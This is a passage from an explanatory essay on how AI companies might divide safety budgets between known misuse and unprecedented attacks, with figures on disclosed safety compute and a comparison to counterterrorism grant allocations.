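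The company should fund defenses against known misuse first when that misuse is causing substantial harm and cheap defenses are still available. It can learn within weeks whether a filter works and move the money if it doesn't. Stopping known offenders may also prevent some unprecedented attacks, since an existing group can develop a new method. The case for this priority is weaker once the company has funded the cheapest defenses. In the example, $4 million removes 59% of known misuse, and the fifth million saves less than half as much as the first. The case is also weaker if blocked attackers turn to something more harmful.

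Unprecedented attacks should come first when the harm would be enormous and irreversible, and when the defense has to be in place before the first attempt. Engineered epidemics meet these conditions better than most cyberattacks, because a company can restore its files from a backup. The case for putting them first is especially strong when few people have worked on the problem, since the first safeguards may remove much more risk than later ones. But there must be some evidence that the defense would work, because multiplying a huge loss by a guessed reduction in risk can justify almost any expense. Tests can provide part of that evidence, for instance by showing that skilled people fail to get dangerous help from a safeguarded model.

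Both sets of conditions can hold at once, in which case the company should split the money and move it as returns change. It should also revise the split when a new model makes an unprecedented attack easier, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

### What companies and governments disclose

AI companies have published a few figures on safety spending, but none that divide it between repeated and unprecedented attacks. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate of how much extra computing power its new monitoring uses. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Anthropic's estimate for a single week, July 13–20. The two percentages can't be compared because the first is an increase in computing power and the second is a share of the computing power used for research and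 development. Both leave out the salaries of investigators and outside experts.

Neither AI companies nor government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute appear to publish a budget divided this way. The companies clearly work on both kinds of attack, since their misuse reports deal mostly with familiar ones and their safety frameworks mostly with new ones. The number of pages they devote to each kind is not a reliable measure of how much they spend on it.

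Because counterterrorism grant figures are public, outsiders can compare them with expected losses. In Shan and Zhuang's data, New York had 52% of the expected property losses among the 47 urban areas but received 7% of the 2004 grants. Fresno, California, received $7.1 million against expected losses of $0.2 million. Bier attributes such patterns partly to politics, as Congress guaranteed every state a minimum share of one large grant program and another expanded from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Property losses leave out deaths, so the comparison doesn't prove that Fresno's grant was a mistake, but outsiders can use it to ask officials about a specific discrepancy.

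AI companies could allow similar scrutiny by publishing the shares of their defense budgets they spend on known misuse, unprecedented attacks, defenses that serve both, and exploration. Attackers would learn little from such broad figures about how any particular safeguard works.
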